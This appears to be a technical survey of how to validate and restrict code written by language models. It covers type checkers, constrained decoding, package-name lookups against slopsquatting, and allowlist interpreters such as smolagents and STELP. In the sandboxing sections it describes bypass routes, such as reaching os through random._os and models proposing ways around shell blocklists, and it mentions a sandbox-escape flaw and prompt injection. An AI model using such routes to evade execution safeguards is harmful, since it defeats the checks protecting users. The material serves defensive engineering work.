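Even a perfect comparison of texts can miss faults in a program that moves real objects. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, describe a RAPID program that picks up boxes with a suction cup. For boxes 200 mm tall, it reused a release height that was right for boxes 100 mm tall. The tip of the tool was inside the taller box at release, and the box didn't come off. The code was valid and the robot could reach every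 position, and only a simulation of the robot cell exposed the fault.

Within those limits, the comparison catches edits that format checks and linters miss. For example, a validator that allowed changes only to line 8 of the log script would reject an edit that also pointed the script at the `invoices` folder.

The same rule protects working parts of a file during repairs. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) used models to prepare input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground flow and rock movement. In an early version, a model rewrote a whole file to clear some warnings and removed the event that drove the simulation, which then ended without taking a time step. Their later system accepts only small edits to a supplied file and checks that the rest of the required content remains. In tests with three planted defects, one local edit fixed each defect,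 and the simulations then passed all checks.

### The cost of the rules

Rules of this kind take little code and run quickly, but it takes effort to know which rules to write and to find the mistakes in them. The LAMMPS checker listed on PyPI is a download of about 17 kilobytes, and the steel audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

The more complete a validator becomes, the closer it comes to being a program that could do the job itself. Fares and Herbold acknowledge that ordinary code could make their three changes to robot routines, using rules comparable to the validator's. They still see reasons to use a model, because a small firm may lack the skills to write that code and a model handles odd cases in old code better.

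Taverniers and colleagues worked with code closer to ordinary programs and measured what each step added. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote input files for two problems in storing carbon dioxide underground, with 20 attempts for each version of the system.

| Version | Valid structure | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
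| With normalisation as well | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With physical values computed by rules as well | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation was enough to make every file well formed, but none of those files led to an acceptable simulation. The starting conditions or the well controls were wrong until ordinary code calculated them. Normalisation also helped, but only when combined with these calculations. When the researchers computed the physical values for 20 saved files, 9 led to accepted simulations without normalisation and all 20 did with it.

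The acceptance test had to compare each file with the request, because physical checks alone let errors through. In one case, the user asked to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then stop. The model's files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and included no stop. The stored mass matched the injected mass, so the conservation check passed. In another test, a sealing layer of rock had the permeability of the storage layer. That value was plausible but wrong for the sealing layer, and the simulation passed every physical check.

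Twenty out of twenty is a strong result, but the researchers had added rules as they met errors during development, so it shows how well the rules work on problems they were built for. The method also helped, though less, with a second simulator, OpenFOAM, which takes its inputs in a different form, as a directory of files. Construction rules raised the share of passing cases from 10% to 50% on one fluid-flow problem and from 10% to 60% on another.

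How widely a rule can be reused depends on what it describes. A grammar for LAMMPS works for every LAMMPS task, at least until a new version changes the language. Comparing old and new text requires only a precise request and a way to divide a program into parts, so it could work in most languages, although Fares and Herbold warn that their results may not hold in firms without strict coding guidelines. Numerical limits are the least reusable. Siboni and colleagues audited their controllers for mills that can take up to 50 mm off a slab in one pass. When they later simulated a mill with a 60 mm limit, some of the audited controllers read past the end of the action mask and crashed.

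## Type checkers and library functions that do not exist

The LAMMPS parser can reject an invented option because it has a list of the real ones. A type checker can do the same for ordinary Python if it has descriptions of the libraries the program uses. This helps catch library hallucinations, where model-written code uses a package, function or argument that does not exist. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, attribute and type errors made up about two-thirds of failures, although not all of these errors involved libraries.

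### One invented argument

Suppose a model revises the log script so that it won't crash if another program has already deleted a file:

```python
os.remove(path, missing_ok=True)
```

The function `os.remove` exists, but it has no `missing_ok` argument. That argument belongs to another deletion function, `Path.unlink` in the `pathlib` module. When Python reaches this line, it raises a TypeError and deletes nothing. It reaches the line only if the folder contains a file more than thirty days old, so a test on a folder of new files would pass.

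The line is grammatical, and Pyflakes accepts it because the program defines both `os` and `path`. A type checker also reads a type stub, a file that lists a library's functions and their parameters without the code inside them. The stub for `os` contains this entry, slightly simplified:

```python
def remove(path: str, *, dir_fd: int | None = None) -> None: ...
```

When code calls `os.remove` with a `missing_ok` argument, the type checker traces `os` to the imported module, finds `remove` in the stub and matches the first argument to `path`. It then looks for a parameter named `missing_ok`. The only remaining parameter is `dir_fd`, so the checker reports an error without running the code.

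Mypy and Pyright are Python's two best-known type checkers. By default, Mypy skips the body of any function that has no type annotations. The script's `clean(folder)` has none, so Mypy would miss the error unless someone changed that setting. Pyright checks such functions too, inferring types where it can.

An open-ended argument list hides the same mistake from both:

```python
def delete(path, **options):
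    os.remove(path, **options)

delete("old.log", missing_ok=True)
```

The two asterisks mean that `delete` accepts arguments of any name and passes them on. The last line therefore fits the definition of `delete`, and inside the function the checker can't determine which names `options` will contain. Many libraries work this way. Matplotlib's `plot` function accepts arbitrary named arguments for line styling, so a checker reports no error for `line_thickness=3`, although the correct name is `linewidth` and the call fails when it runs.

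Stubs must also match the installed version of the library. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) lists `tf.Session()` as an example of an imaginary feature, but it worked in the first version of TensorFlow. It also lists `numpy_indexed`, a real package that the test environment did not include. Code from a model can be correct for the libraries that existed when its training data was written and still fail with current versions of the libraries.

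### Four ways of looking for hallucinations

Miranda-Pena and colleagues compared Mypy and Pyright with a grammar they generated automatically from the libraries' documentation and with a prompt asking the model o3-mini whether the code would run. They gave both type checkers automatically generated stubs.

Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models wrote the code for tasks from three Python benchmarks. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems that use seven libraries. ODEX has very short requests and covers 79 libraries, and BigCodeBench covers 139 libraries. The table shows the range of each method's recall on hallucinations across the six models.

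| Method | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar from documentation | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini as judge | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

The paper's headline range for static tools, 14–85% of hallucinations, comes from Pyright. Its range of 16–70% for all errors also comes from Pyright and leaves out a few higher results on ODEX. The o3-mini judge did better than Pyright on code from the smallest models but much worse on code from the larger ones, at least on DS-1000. The grammar found little because it recognises a library only by its name or usual abbreviation, so it can check `np.mean` but not a method called on a variable that holds a table.

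The paper also reports hallucinations in 8.1–40% of responses, but the upper figure is probably too high. It comes from the small model Granite on BigCodeBench, where only 39% of programs failed to run, including any that stopped at an invented function. The paper's formula divides by the number of errors, not responses. If the 40% is a share of errors, about 16% of Granite's responses contained a hallucination.

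Pyright was far more useful on DS-1000 than on BigCodeBench. For GPT-4's code, it flagged 62% of errors on DS-1000 with 50% precision, and 20% of errors on BigCodeBench with 34% precision. About 20% of GPT-4's BigCodeBench programs failed to run, so flagged programs were more likely to fail than the average program, but about two-thirds of them had no error.

Programs that Mypy flagged were sometimes less likely to contain an error than programs picked at random. On DS-1000, 23.2% of GPT-4's programs failed to run, but only 16% of those that Mypy flagged contained an error. Mypy flagged an estimated 23% of the failing programs and 36% of the working ones. Gaps in the generated stubs could explain this, since a checker reports a real function as missing if the stub omits it. A developer who wants to use a type checker to decide which code to run should first test it on code that is known to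 work.

### Flags for the wrong reason

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also examined a sample of hallucinations by hand. On DS-1000, the static tools had flagged 56.7% of the sampled cases, but only 37.6% for the right reason. The automatic count treats any error reported in a broken program as a detection, so a program that calls an invented method on line 10 counts as caught even if the checker only flags a valid expression on line 3.

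Such coincidences are common in Python because a value's type can depend on details that a checker fails to track. In pandas, a library for tables, selecting one column produces a Series and selecting a list of columns produces a DataFrame, which has different methods. A checker that infers the wrong type may flag correct code and accept an invented method. On ODEX, many of the functions returned nothing, and a checker can easily report the missing return value whether or not the code also contains a hallucination.

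A gate that only blocks code would have stopped these programs anyway. But if the gate returns the report to a model for repair, the report directs the model to the wrong line.

The researchers then judged, for each sampled case, whether a better tool of the same kind could have found the hallucination. The answers give estimated ceilings of 48.5% to 77%, depending on the benchmark. They are matters of judgement, although two annotators agreed on about 90% of the cases that both labelled. The researchers also recorded what had caused each hallucination:

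| Cause | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of a value or its type | 57.1% | 42.4% | 34.2% |
| Misusing a library's definitions | 14.7% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Faulty logic, or dependence on the data | 8.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Ambiguous request | 1.1% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| Faulty or overly narrow tests | 18.6% | 8.0% | 18.1% |

Static tools could in principle handle most errors from the first two causes. The third often depends on information that isn't in the code, such as whether a column mixes numbers with text. The last two are largely faults in the benchmarks. For instance, a BigCodeBench request might refer to a "dataset", and the model might write code for a pandas table when the tests supply a NumPy array. The resulting error looks like a misused library, but a person could have made the same guess. The ceilings therefore depend on both what type checkers can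 do and how clearly the tasks are written.

### Repairs from a checker's report

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested whether the reports helped with repair by giving o3-mini the programs that had failed to run, either alone or with output from Mypy or Pyright. The table gives the share of all GPT-4's programs that ran, followed by the share that passed the tests.

| Repair | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
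|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8%, 47.7% | 57.0%, 35.2% | 79.6%, 46.0% |
| o3-mini alone | 85.3%, 49.3% | 67.5%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 47.2% |
| With Mypy | 82.5%, 49.1% | 67.5%, 43.0% | 80.0%, 46.1% |
| With Pyright | 82.1%, 48.7% | 68.1%, 43.2% | 80.4%, 46.1% |

The type checkers' reports did not improve results on ODEX and apparently worsened them on the other two benchmarks. One likely reason is that the checkers flagged correct code, and o3-mini may have used its attempt trying to fix it.

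Repair also made more programs run than it made correct. On DS-1000, o3-mini alone raised the share of GPT-4's programs that ran by 8.5 percentage points, but it raised the share that passed by only 1.6 points.

The experiment favoured o3-mini by giving it only programs that had failed. In a real pipeline that used Pyright to choose which programs to repair, half of the GPT-4 programs it flagged on DS-1000 would have had no error, and repairing them could have introduced errors.

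### Allowing only valid tokens

Another approach, constrained decoding, prevents the error while the model is writing. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would make a valid program impossible and chooses from the rest. Services use the same method to enforce a format such as JSON.

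Let *L* be the set of valid programs. The constraint has to work on unfinished text, so it uses the set of all beginnings of valid programs:

*L*ᵖ = { *s* : there is some *s*′ such that *ss*′ is in *L* }

If the text so far is *s*, the system allows a token *t* only when *st* is also in *L*ᵖ. An ordinary parser or type checker can't test this, because it checks finished programs and would reject nearly every unfinished one.

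In *SynCode*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024) built such a system for grammars. Their example is a small calculator language with four functions: `math_exp`, `math_sqrt`, `math_sin` and `math_cos`. When they asked the model LLaMA-7B for the area of an equilateral triangle, it produced `math_area`, which is not in the language. With SynCode running, the model could still write `math`, but the system then removed `_area` from the possible continuations, and the model generated `_sqrt` instead.

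For Python and Go, SynCode eliminated 96.07% of syntax errors. The rest occurred because the model reached its length limit before finishing the program. The models were small, and current ones make few syntax errors in common languages, so there are now fewer errors to eliminate. The grammar also can't prevent most library hallucinations. The calculator's grammar lists every function, but Python's grammar allows any function or argument name in a call, so it accepts `missing_ok`. SynCode also doesn't check whether a program defines a variable before using it.

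Miranda-Pena and colleagues added library functions to Python's grammar. In one DS-1000 task, a model had to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart that marks each value with a line and a dot. Without the grammar, the model gave Matplotlib's `stem` function an argument that the installed version lacked. When the grammar constrained its output, the model used only real arguments, but the program still drew the wrong chart because, like the unconstrained one, it didn't set `orientation`, the argument that makes the plot horizontal.

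The overall results were also poor. Granite's pass rate fell from 8.9% to 6.5% on DS-1000 and from 16.0% to 12.7% on BigCodeBench, and rose only from 18.0% to 18.6% on ODEX. The average response took about 35 seconds instead of 22. The grammar blocked any valid option that the documentation omitted, so the model had to write something else.

### Constraining types

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, applied the same idea to types. They chose TypeScript, where 94% of the compilation errors in their tests were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors. Their example is this unfinished function:

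```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

| Next text | Grammar | Types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | reject | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accept | reject | no variable is called `number` |
| `()` | accept | reject | `num` is a number, not a function |
| `, 10)` | accept | reject | `parseInt` needs text |
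| `.toString()` | accept | accept | it turns the number into text |

CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The type constraint rules out that option by searching for a route from the type the code has to the type it needs. Numbers have a `toString` function that returns text, which `parseInt` requires. The search therefore allows the model to begin `.toString`, and it completes the line correctly.

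With six open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters, the method cut compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, averaged over writing new code and translating it from Python. Correctness improved much less, with pass@1 rising by a relative 3.5% when the models wrote new code. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval and from 76.3% to 76.6% on MBPP. Generation took 39% to 52% longer.

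These figures depend on an unusual procedure. Because the system supports only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues first let each model write without the constraint and kept every program that compiled. They applied the constraint only when the model retried the programs that had failed to compile, so it could not break a program that already compiled.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same system on the same six models but constrained every attempt. Unconstrained code passed more tests than constrained code in nearly every setting. On HumanEval, with the least random sampling, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

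The main problem was valid code that the system did not support. In one task, a model was about to call `isPalindrome` and define it further down, which TypeScript permits. The system allowed calls only to functions that already existed, so after the model had written `is`, the closest match was the built-in `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The model used it, and the finished program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the system's constraints, the system would have rejected 982.

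Biagiola and colleagues also tested a complete grammar for TOML, a simple format for settings files. With it, Gemma 2 2B produced exactly the right file 48.1% of the time, up from 31.3%. The newer Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 62.5% with or without the grammar, because it made almost no syntax errors. When the researchers changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9%. The space doesn't affect the line's meaning, but the model was far more likely to include it than to leave it out.

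The two studies are compatible. A constraint that covers only part of a language can help a model that has already failed, but it does harm when it overrides code that would have worked. The sensible order is to let the model generate code without constraints, run the real compiler, and constrain only the retry. Constraining the retry still requires access to the model's token probabilities, which most developers don't have for closed models.

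### When someone registers an invented package

A call to a function that doesn't exist usually just crashes the program. Invented packages are more dangerous because anyone can publish a real package under the invented name. PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm, allow this if the name is unused, and neither reviews first uploads.

Suppose a model writes the log script with `import logsweeper` (a name invented for this example) and tells the user to install `logsweeper` first. If no such package exists, the installation fails harmlessly. But an attacker who has asked the same model similar questions may have noticed the name and published malware under it. A user who follows the instruction then installs the attacker's code, which can run during installation, before the script starts. A sandbox protects the user only if the installation also happens inside it.

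*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack. Spracklen and colleagues published the main early measurement in 2025, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that in that study, an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

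Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The open model, DeepSeek, was no longer worse than the others, but the best of the five only matched the best model from 2024. All five invented 104 of the same names. An attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models, though some of the names are in protected namespaces that outsiders can't use.

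Registration appears uncommon so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had become real packages about six months later. At least one of them contained malware, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### What a registry lookup can establish

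The obvious static check is to extract every package name from the code and look it up. This reliably finds unregistered names, and the system can prompt the model for another solution before installing anything, which reduces broken runs.

Checking whether a package name is registered does much less against harmful invented names than against harmless ones. An unregistered name fails to install and does no damage. Once an attacker registers the name, the lookup succeeds and the check lets the package through. Used alone, the check can prevent harm only indirectly, by removing an invented name from saved code or instructions before someone registers it.

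Lookups also raise false alarms, because the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. For example, `import yaml` loads the PyYAML package in Python. Churilov's earlier figures included some correct imports of this kind as hallucinations. Correcting this and other mistakes, such as using an outdated list of packages, lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth. Of the names Churilov listed as invented by all five models, 26 were removed because they were correct imports.

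Replacing an unknown name with the nearest real one would be risky. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from a registered package, but the nearest package may do something different. It may also be malicious, since attackers have long registered misspellings of popular names.

A stronger check also looks at when the package was first published, how many people use it, and whether a database of known malware lists it. A package that appeared last week under a name that models often invent is suspicious, although a new package can be legitimate and an old one can be compromised. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that does a similar check. It collects names from import statements and installation commands, matches import names to packages, and classifies the packages by their metadata. If a package looks invented, the agent prompts the model again with more random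 sampling, and after repeated failures it switches to another model.

More random sampling may produce a different name, but that name could be invented too, so each new reply needs the same check. For a product that needs only a few libraries, it is simpler to install reviewed versions in advance and refuse everything else.

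## Interpreters that allow only listed imports and calls

Developers can guard against invented package names by allowing only reviewed packages, and they can restrict everything else a program does in the same way. The developer lists the imports, functions and kinds of statement that model-written code may use, and the interpreter blocks the rest. The audit for the steel mill included such import checks, but the controllers were small formulas that needed no libraries. General agents are harder to restrict because they write a new Python program for each step of a task, and the next step may need almost anything.

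### How smolagents runs a program

smolagents is an open-source agent library from Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models. It does not hand the model's code to the ordinary Python interpreter. As Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains, the library has its own interpreter, called `LocalPythonExecutor`, which parses the code and then carries out the syntax tree one operation at a time. If the tree contains an operation that the interpreter doesn't define, the program stops with an error.

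An import works only if the module is on an allowlist. The default list has eleven modules, for things like mathematics, dates and text patterns, and the developer can add others. In a later version, Hugging Face tightened the rule so that allowing a package no longer allows its submodules. To allow all of NumPy's submodules, for example, a developer has to write `numpy.*` instead of `numpy`.

The interpreter also limits how much work the code can do by counting elementary operations and stopping a `while` loop after a million iterations. The current reference page, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, lists a default time limit of 30 seconds.

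### One program accepted and one refused

Suppose an agent already has a list of file sizes in bytes and must report how many kilobytes the log files occupy, rounded up. The model writes:

```python
import math

sizes = {"app.log": 5300, "notes.txt": 1200, "db.log": 8900}
total = 0
for name in sizes:
    if name.endswith(".log"):
        total += sizes[name]
print(math.ceil(total / 1000))
```

The interpreter first parses the whole text, which would expose any syntax error. It then reaches the Import node, finds `math` on the list of allowed imports and loads it. At the next two nodes, it assigns a dictionary to `sizes` and zero to `total`. It runs the loop body three times. The condition is false for `notes.txt`, so only the other two sizes are added to `total`, which ends at 14,200. The last node calls `math.ceil` on 14.2 and prints 15. The interpreter captures this output, and smolagents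 passes it back to the model.

The interpreter stops the script for deleting old logs at its first line, `import os`, because `os` is not on the default list, so the script deletes nothing. The error message names the forbidden module and lists the permitted ones, which is enough information for a model to generate a different approach.

An import list is not enough, because modules import one another. Python's `random` module, which is on the default list, holds a reference to `os` under the name `_os`, so a program that imports only `random` could reach `os` through `random._os`. smolagents checks for this and stops the program with the message "Forbidden access to module: os". In a 2025 post, Hugging Face announced a more general check, in which the interpreter inspects the value each operation returns and stops if it is a dangerous function or module.

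This last check depends on values that exist only while the program runs, so it is not static. It is harder to evade than a text search, because a function whose name is hidden from a scanner still appears as a value.

However, because the interpreter checks the program during the run, it can block a line after earlier lines have already taken effect. If a program sends an email on line 3 and tries to import `os` on line 10, the interpreter blocks the import after the email has gone. When the model corrects line 10 and the system runs the new version from the top, the program sends the email again. LlmFix's import step had the same problem.

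### CaveAgent's three rules

*CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) runs code in a Python session that stays open between steps, so a table the model loads in one step is still there in the next. Before each new piece of code runs, CaveAgent analyses its syntax tree with three kinds of rule.

| Rule | What it refuses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ImportRule | modules without authorisation | `import os` |
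| FunctionRule | calls to dangerous functions | `eval(text)`, which runs a piece of text as code |
| AttributeRule | attributes that could lead around the other two rules | `random._os` |

If the code breaks a rule, CaveAgent returns a structured error to the model, which can send a corrected version without losing the variables from earlier steps. CaveAgent checks the code before running it, so a rejected program has no effects that the second attempt could repeat.

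After that, though, the code runs in an ordinary Python session. The three rules check only the code's text, so they can't catch problems that depend on what a variable will hold. FunctionRule also lists forbidden calls rather than permitted ones, so it covers only the functions someone thought to include.

Import rules don't restrict what a program does with objects already in the open session. CaveAgent lets a developer place live objects there, and Ran and colleagues give database connections as an example. A program can use such a connection to do whatever the connection's account permits. It could delete a table without importing anything or calling a function with a suspicious name.

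On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, Ran and colleagues' agent beat conventional JSON tool calls in 11 of 12 comparisons, though several of the gains were within the variation between runs. None of their four experimental questions concerns the security rules, so they give no figures for how many dangerous programs the rules stop or how many harmless ones they refuse. Hugging Face gives no such figures for smolagents either. It reports having used the interpreter in many settings without seeing any damage, but doesn't say how many programs it ran or whether any of them attempted something harmful.

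### STELP's restricted Python

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements. The team built the system at the American bank Capital One for settings where code must run immediately and nobody can review it. STELP is short for "Secure Transpiler and Executor of LLM-Generated Programs", and its transpiler translates a program's source code into new source code with safety controls built in.

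STELP's first stage parses the code and compares the tree with a permitted subset of Python's grammar. The second replaces each node with a call to a function that performs the same operation under supervision. For `x = 1 + 3`, one function performs the addition and another stores the result. The function that handles calls checks each name against a list of permitted functions before it runs anything. STELP translates and executes one statement at a time, so in practice it works much like smolagents' interpreter. It can also add time limits and automatic retries to calls to outside services.

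The developer decides how much to permit. For their tests, Shinde and colleagues used this configuration:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Grammar | functions, loops, conditions, assignments and similar, but no class definitions |
| Built-in functions | about 25, such as `len`, `sorted` and `print` |
| Library modules | `collections`, `copy`, `hashlib`, `math`, `random`, `re`, `string`, `typing` |
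| Always refused | `exec`, `eval` and loops that begin `while True` |
| Iterations per loop | 100,000 |
| Loops inside loops | 5 levels |
| Functions calling functions | 20 levels |
| Running time | 200 milliseconds |

These rules exclude a lot of correct Python. Programmers often write `while True` loops that exit with `break`, and a function that calls itself 25 times is not unusual.

One of the paper's examples shows the drawback of enforcing rules during the run. A program searches Wikipedia, saves an entry to a database and then tries to open a network connection. The first two actions are on the list of permitted tools. STELP stops the program at the third, after the entry has been saved.

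### What STELP blocked

To test STELP's safety, Shinde and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B insert a weakness into copies of the correct solutions to the 164 HumanEval exercises. Human annotators discarded the copies in which the insertion had gone wrong. The 470 unsafe programs that remained covered twelve classes from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and STELP blocked all of them.

| Weakness | Programs, all blocked |
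|---|---|
| Loop that never ends | 50 |
| Running code fetched from an untrusted source | 45 |
| Running text as code | 41 |
| Using memory or other resources without limit | 41 |
| Deadlock, where parts of a program wait for each other forever | 40 |
| Letting outside input choose which code to load | 39 |
| Rebuilding objects from untrusted data | 39 |
| Starting costly work repeatedly in a loop | 38 |
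| Passing a value of the wrong type | 36 |
| Opening files that should be off limits | 35 |
| Writing past the end of a list | 34 |
| Opening a file and never closing it | 32 |

It also let 98.1% of the safe solutions run, about 161 of the 164. Meta's CodeShield, a pattern-based scanner for model-written code, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

A recall of 100% sounds better than it is. The exercises ask for small computations on numbers and text, and a correct solution never needs to open a file, start a thread or contact a server. Almost any weakness that involves the outside world therefore uses a function that the configuration doesn't list. The reasons that STELP gave for its refusals confirm this:

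| Reason for stopping the program | Programs |
|---|---|
| Function not on the list | 311 |
| `while True` loop | 70 |
| Ordinary Python error, such as a missing key or a wrong type | 30 |
| Import not on the list | 22 |
| Time limit | 19 |
| Too many levels of function calls | 11 |
| Kind of syntax not on the list | 5 |
| Too many loops inside loops | 2 |

If an application has to read files, `open` would go on the list of allowed calls. STELP would then need another way to distinguish a program that reads the user's spreadsheet from one that reads the system's password file.

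The 30 ordinary errors are not really a success for the allowlist, because standard Python would normally have raised them too. Two of the twelve classes, which account for 70 of the 470 programs, are more about broken runs than harmful ones. Writing past the end of a list raises an error in Python, whereas in C it can overwrite other memory. Using a value of the wrong type usually raises an error in Python too.

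The safe programs were also an easy test, because Shinde and colleagues based the configuration on the smallest set of permissions these same programs needed, then adjusted it slightly. Programs not used in the design would probably be refused more often. The comparison with CodeShield has a similar bias, because according to the paper CodeShield is meant to cover only two of the twelve classes. CodeShield still stopped far more programs than those two classes contain, presumably because a call such as `exec` appears in several of the twelve classes.

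Even on these favourable figures, most refusals could be false alarms in a product where harmful code is rare. Suppose that one program in a hundred is harmful, that STELP blocks all of those and that it wrongly refuses 1.9% of the others. The formula for precision gives

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.019 × 0.99) ≈ 0.35

so about two refusals in three would stop a harmless program. That may be acceptable if a refusal only costs another attempt by the model.

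Shinde and colleagues tested whether a model could repair programs using STELP's error reports. A second model turned each report into advice in plain English, and Llama 3.3 70B used the advice to rewrite the program. This succeeded in under two retries in 90.2% of cases, but 8% of programs needed more than ten. The task was easier than many real ones because the model only had to remove a fault that the program did not need. A program that needs a forbidden function to do its job is harder to repair.

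### Correct output and added time

An interpreter that reimplements Python can handle some rare operation differently from standard Python, so a correct program may return a wrong answer without warning. Shinde and colleagues looked for such differences in STELP using a public collection of Python programs and their expected outputs. All 361 programs they selected as compatible with their configuration produced the right output. This is good evidence that the translation preserves what these programs do. It shows little about how much everyday Python the configuration accepts, because the researchers had already left out the programs it would refuse, and they do not report how many there were.

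They measured speed on 262 programs, running each one 30 times under STELP and 30 times in standard Python.

| Added time per program | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.19 |
| Mean | 4.93 |
| Largest | 520 |

The mean is 26 times the median because of a few slow programs. The slowest adds about 2 milliseconds to the mean (520 divided by 262). STELP adds a little time to every operation, so the delay grows with each pass through a loop. It is far too small to notice in a typical short script, particularly when the agent waits seconds for the model's reply, but it could matter for heavy numerical work in plain Python. The slowest program would have exceeded the 200-millisecond limit in the safety configuration, so the timing test must have used a looser limit.

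smolagents' interpreter should have similar overheads, since it also walks through the tree in Python, but Hugging Face publishes no timings or tests of correctness for it.

### Why permitted names work better than forbidden ones

A blocklist, the opposite of an allowlist, names what a program may not use and accepts everything else. Its author has to think of every route to a harmful result. To stop Python programs from deleting files, for instance, the list must include `os.remove`, the equivalent `os.unlink`, the `pathlib` method for deleting files, and the `shutil` function that deletes a whole folder. It must also include the deletion functions in other libraries and any that a new release may add.

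A program can get around a blocklist by using any one route that the list's author forgot. If there are 20 routes to some result and the author has a 95% chance of remembering each, independently of the others, the chance of a complete list is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, includes one on ShellSieve, a tool that has a model propose ways around a blocklist of shell commands and then tries them in a sandbox. Of 1,709 blocklists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. These figures may be too pessimistic for Python, because the shell offers unusually many ways to write the same command.

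People who write allowlists also forget things, but their omissions tend to come to light over time through ordinary use. If they leave out a harmless function, some program fails, a user complains and they add it. A harmful function missing from a blocklist has no effect until a program uses it, and perhaps nobody notices even then.

An allowlist also makes it safer to explain a refusal to the model. If the model switches from `os.remove` to `os.unlink`, the second call fails too, and the error message can point the model to the allowed functions.

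### What comes with a permitted library

The advantage disappears if the list includes something powerful. Adding `os` to smolagents' list would let the log script run, but it would also permit hundreds of other operations, including deleting other folders, reading environment variables (which often contain passwords) and starting other programs.

Libraries with a narrower purpose have the same problem to a lesser degree. NumPy is for arithmetic on arrays, but it can also save and load files. The pandas function that reads a table accepts a web address in place of a file name. The interpreter also doesn't check what happens inside a library. It walks through the syntax tree of the model's program, but any library function the program calls runs as ordinary code. A single call can do as much work as a million passes through a loop and still count as one operation.

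Hugging Face's example is Pillow, a library for editing images. A program with permission to use it could save thousands of pictures and fill the disk. The tutorial's sample loop makes 10,000 passes, well under the limit of a million, and raises no error. (As printed, it would actually do no harm. The file name lacks the letter `f` that would insert a new number each time, so the program overwrites a single small picture.)

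*Autonomous AI Agents*, an analysis of smolagents by the security company NCC Group, advises developers not to extend the import list. The model's Python should handle logic, arithmetic, text and calls to tools. If the agent needs a database or the internet, the developer should write a tool for that purpose, with its own restrictions.

For the log script, a developer could write two functions and permit nothing else. The model's program might then be:

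```python
for name in list_logs_folder():
    delete_old_log(name)
```

Inside `delete_old_log`, the developer's code checks that the file is in `logs`, that its name ends in `.log` and that it is more than thirty days old. The model left out all three conditions, but the function applies them anyway. This protects against the script's original fault more completely than any method so far, but only because a person wrote the difficult part of the program in advance. An agent with a wide range of tasks would need many such functions.

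### Whether a sandbox makes the checks unnecessary

An early version of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* described the interpreter as "designed for security", though "not watertight". Hugging Face's current description of *smolagents* says the interpreter "provides best-effort mitigations only and is not a security boundary". It tells developers to run untrusted code in a sandbox, either in a container on their own machine or through a hosted service.

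smolagents' interpreter runs in the same process as the agent, with the same files, passwords and network connection. If a program finds one path that the rules don't cover, it can use all of these. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes a flaw that let code escape the interpreter. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. A sandbox restricts what the process can reach, whatever the program's text looks like, so its designer doesn't have to foresee how a harmful program might be written.

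An obscure gap in the interpreter's rules matters more if an attacker is searching for it, since a model will rarely hit one by mistake. An agent that browses the web is exposed to attack whichever supplier its model comes from, because a web page can contain hostile instructions that an uncorrupted model follows. Hugging Face's tutorial lists this danger, called prompt injection, although it also suggests that attacks through such gaps require a corrupted model, which is unlikely with a reputable supplier.

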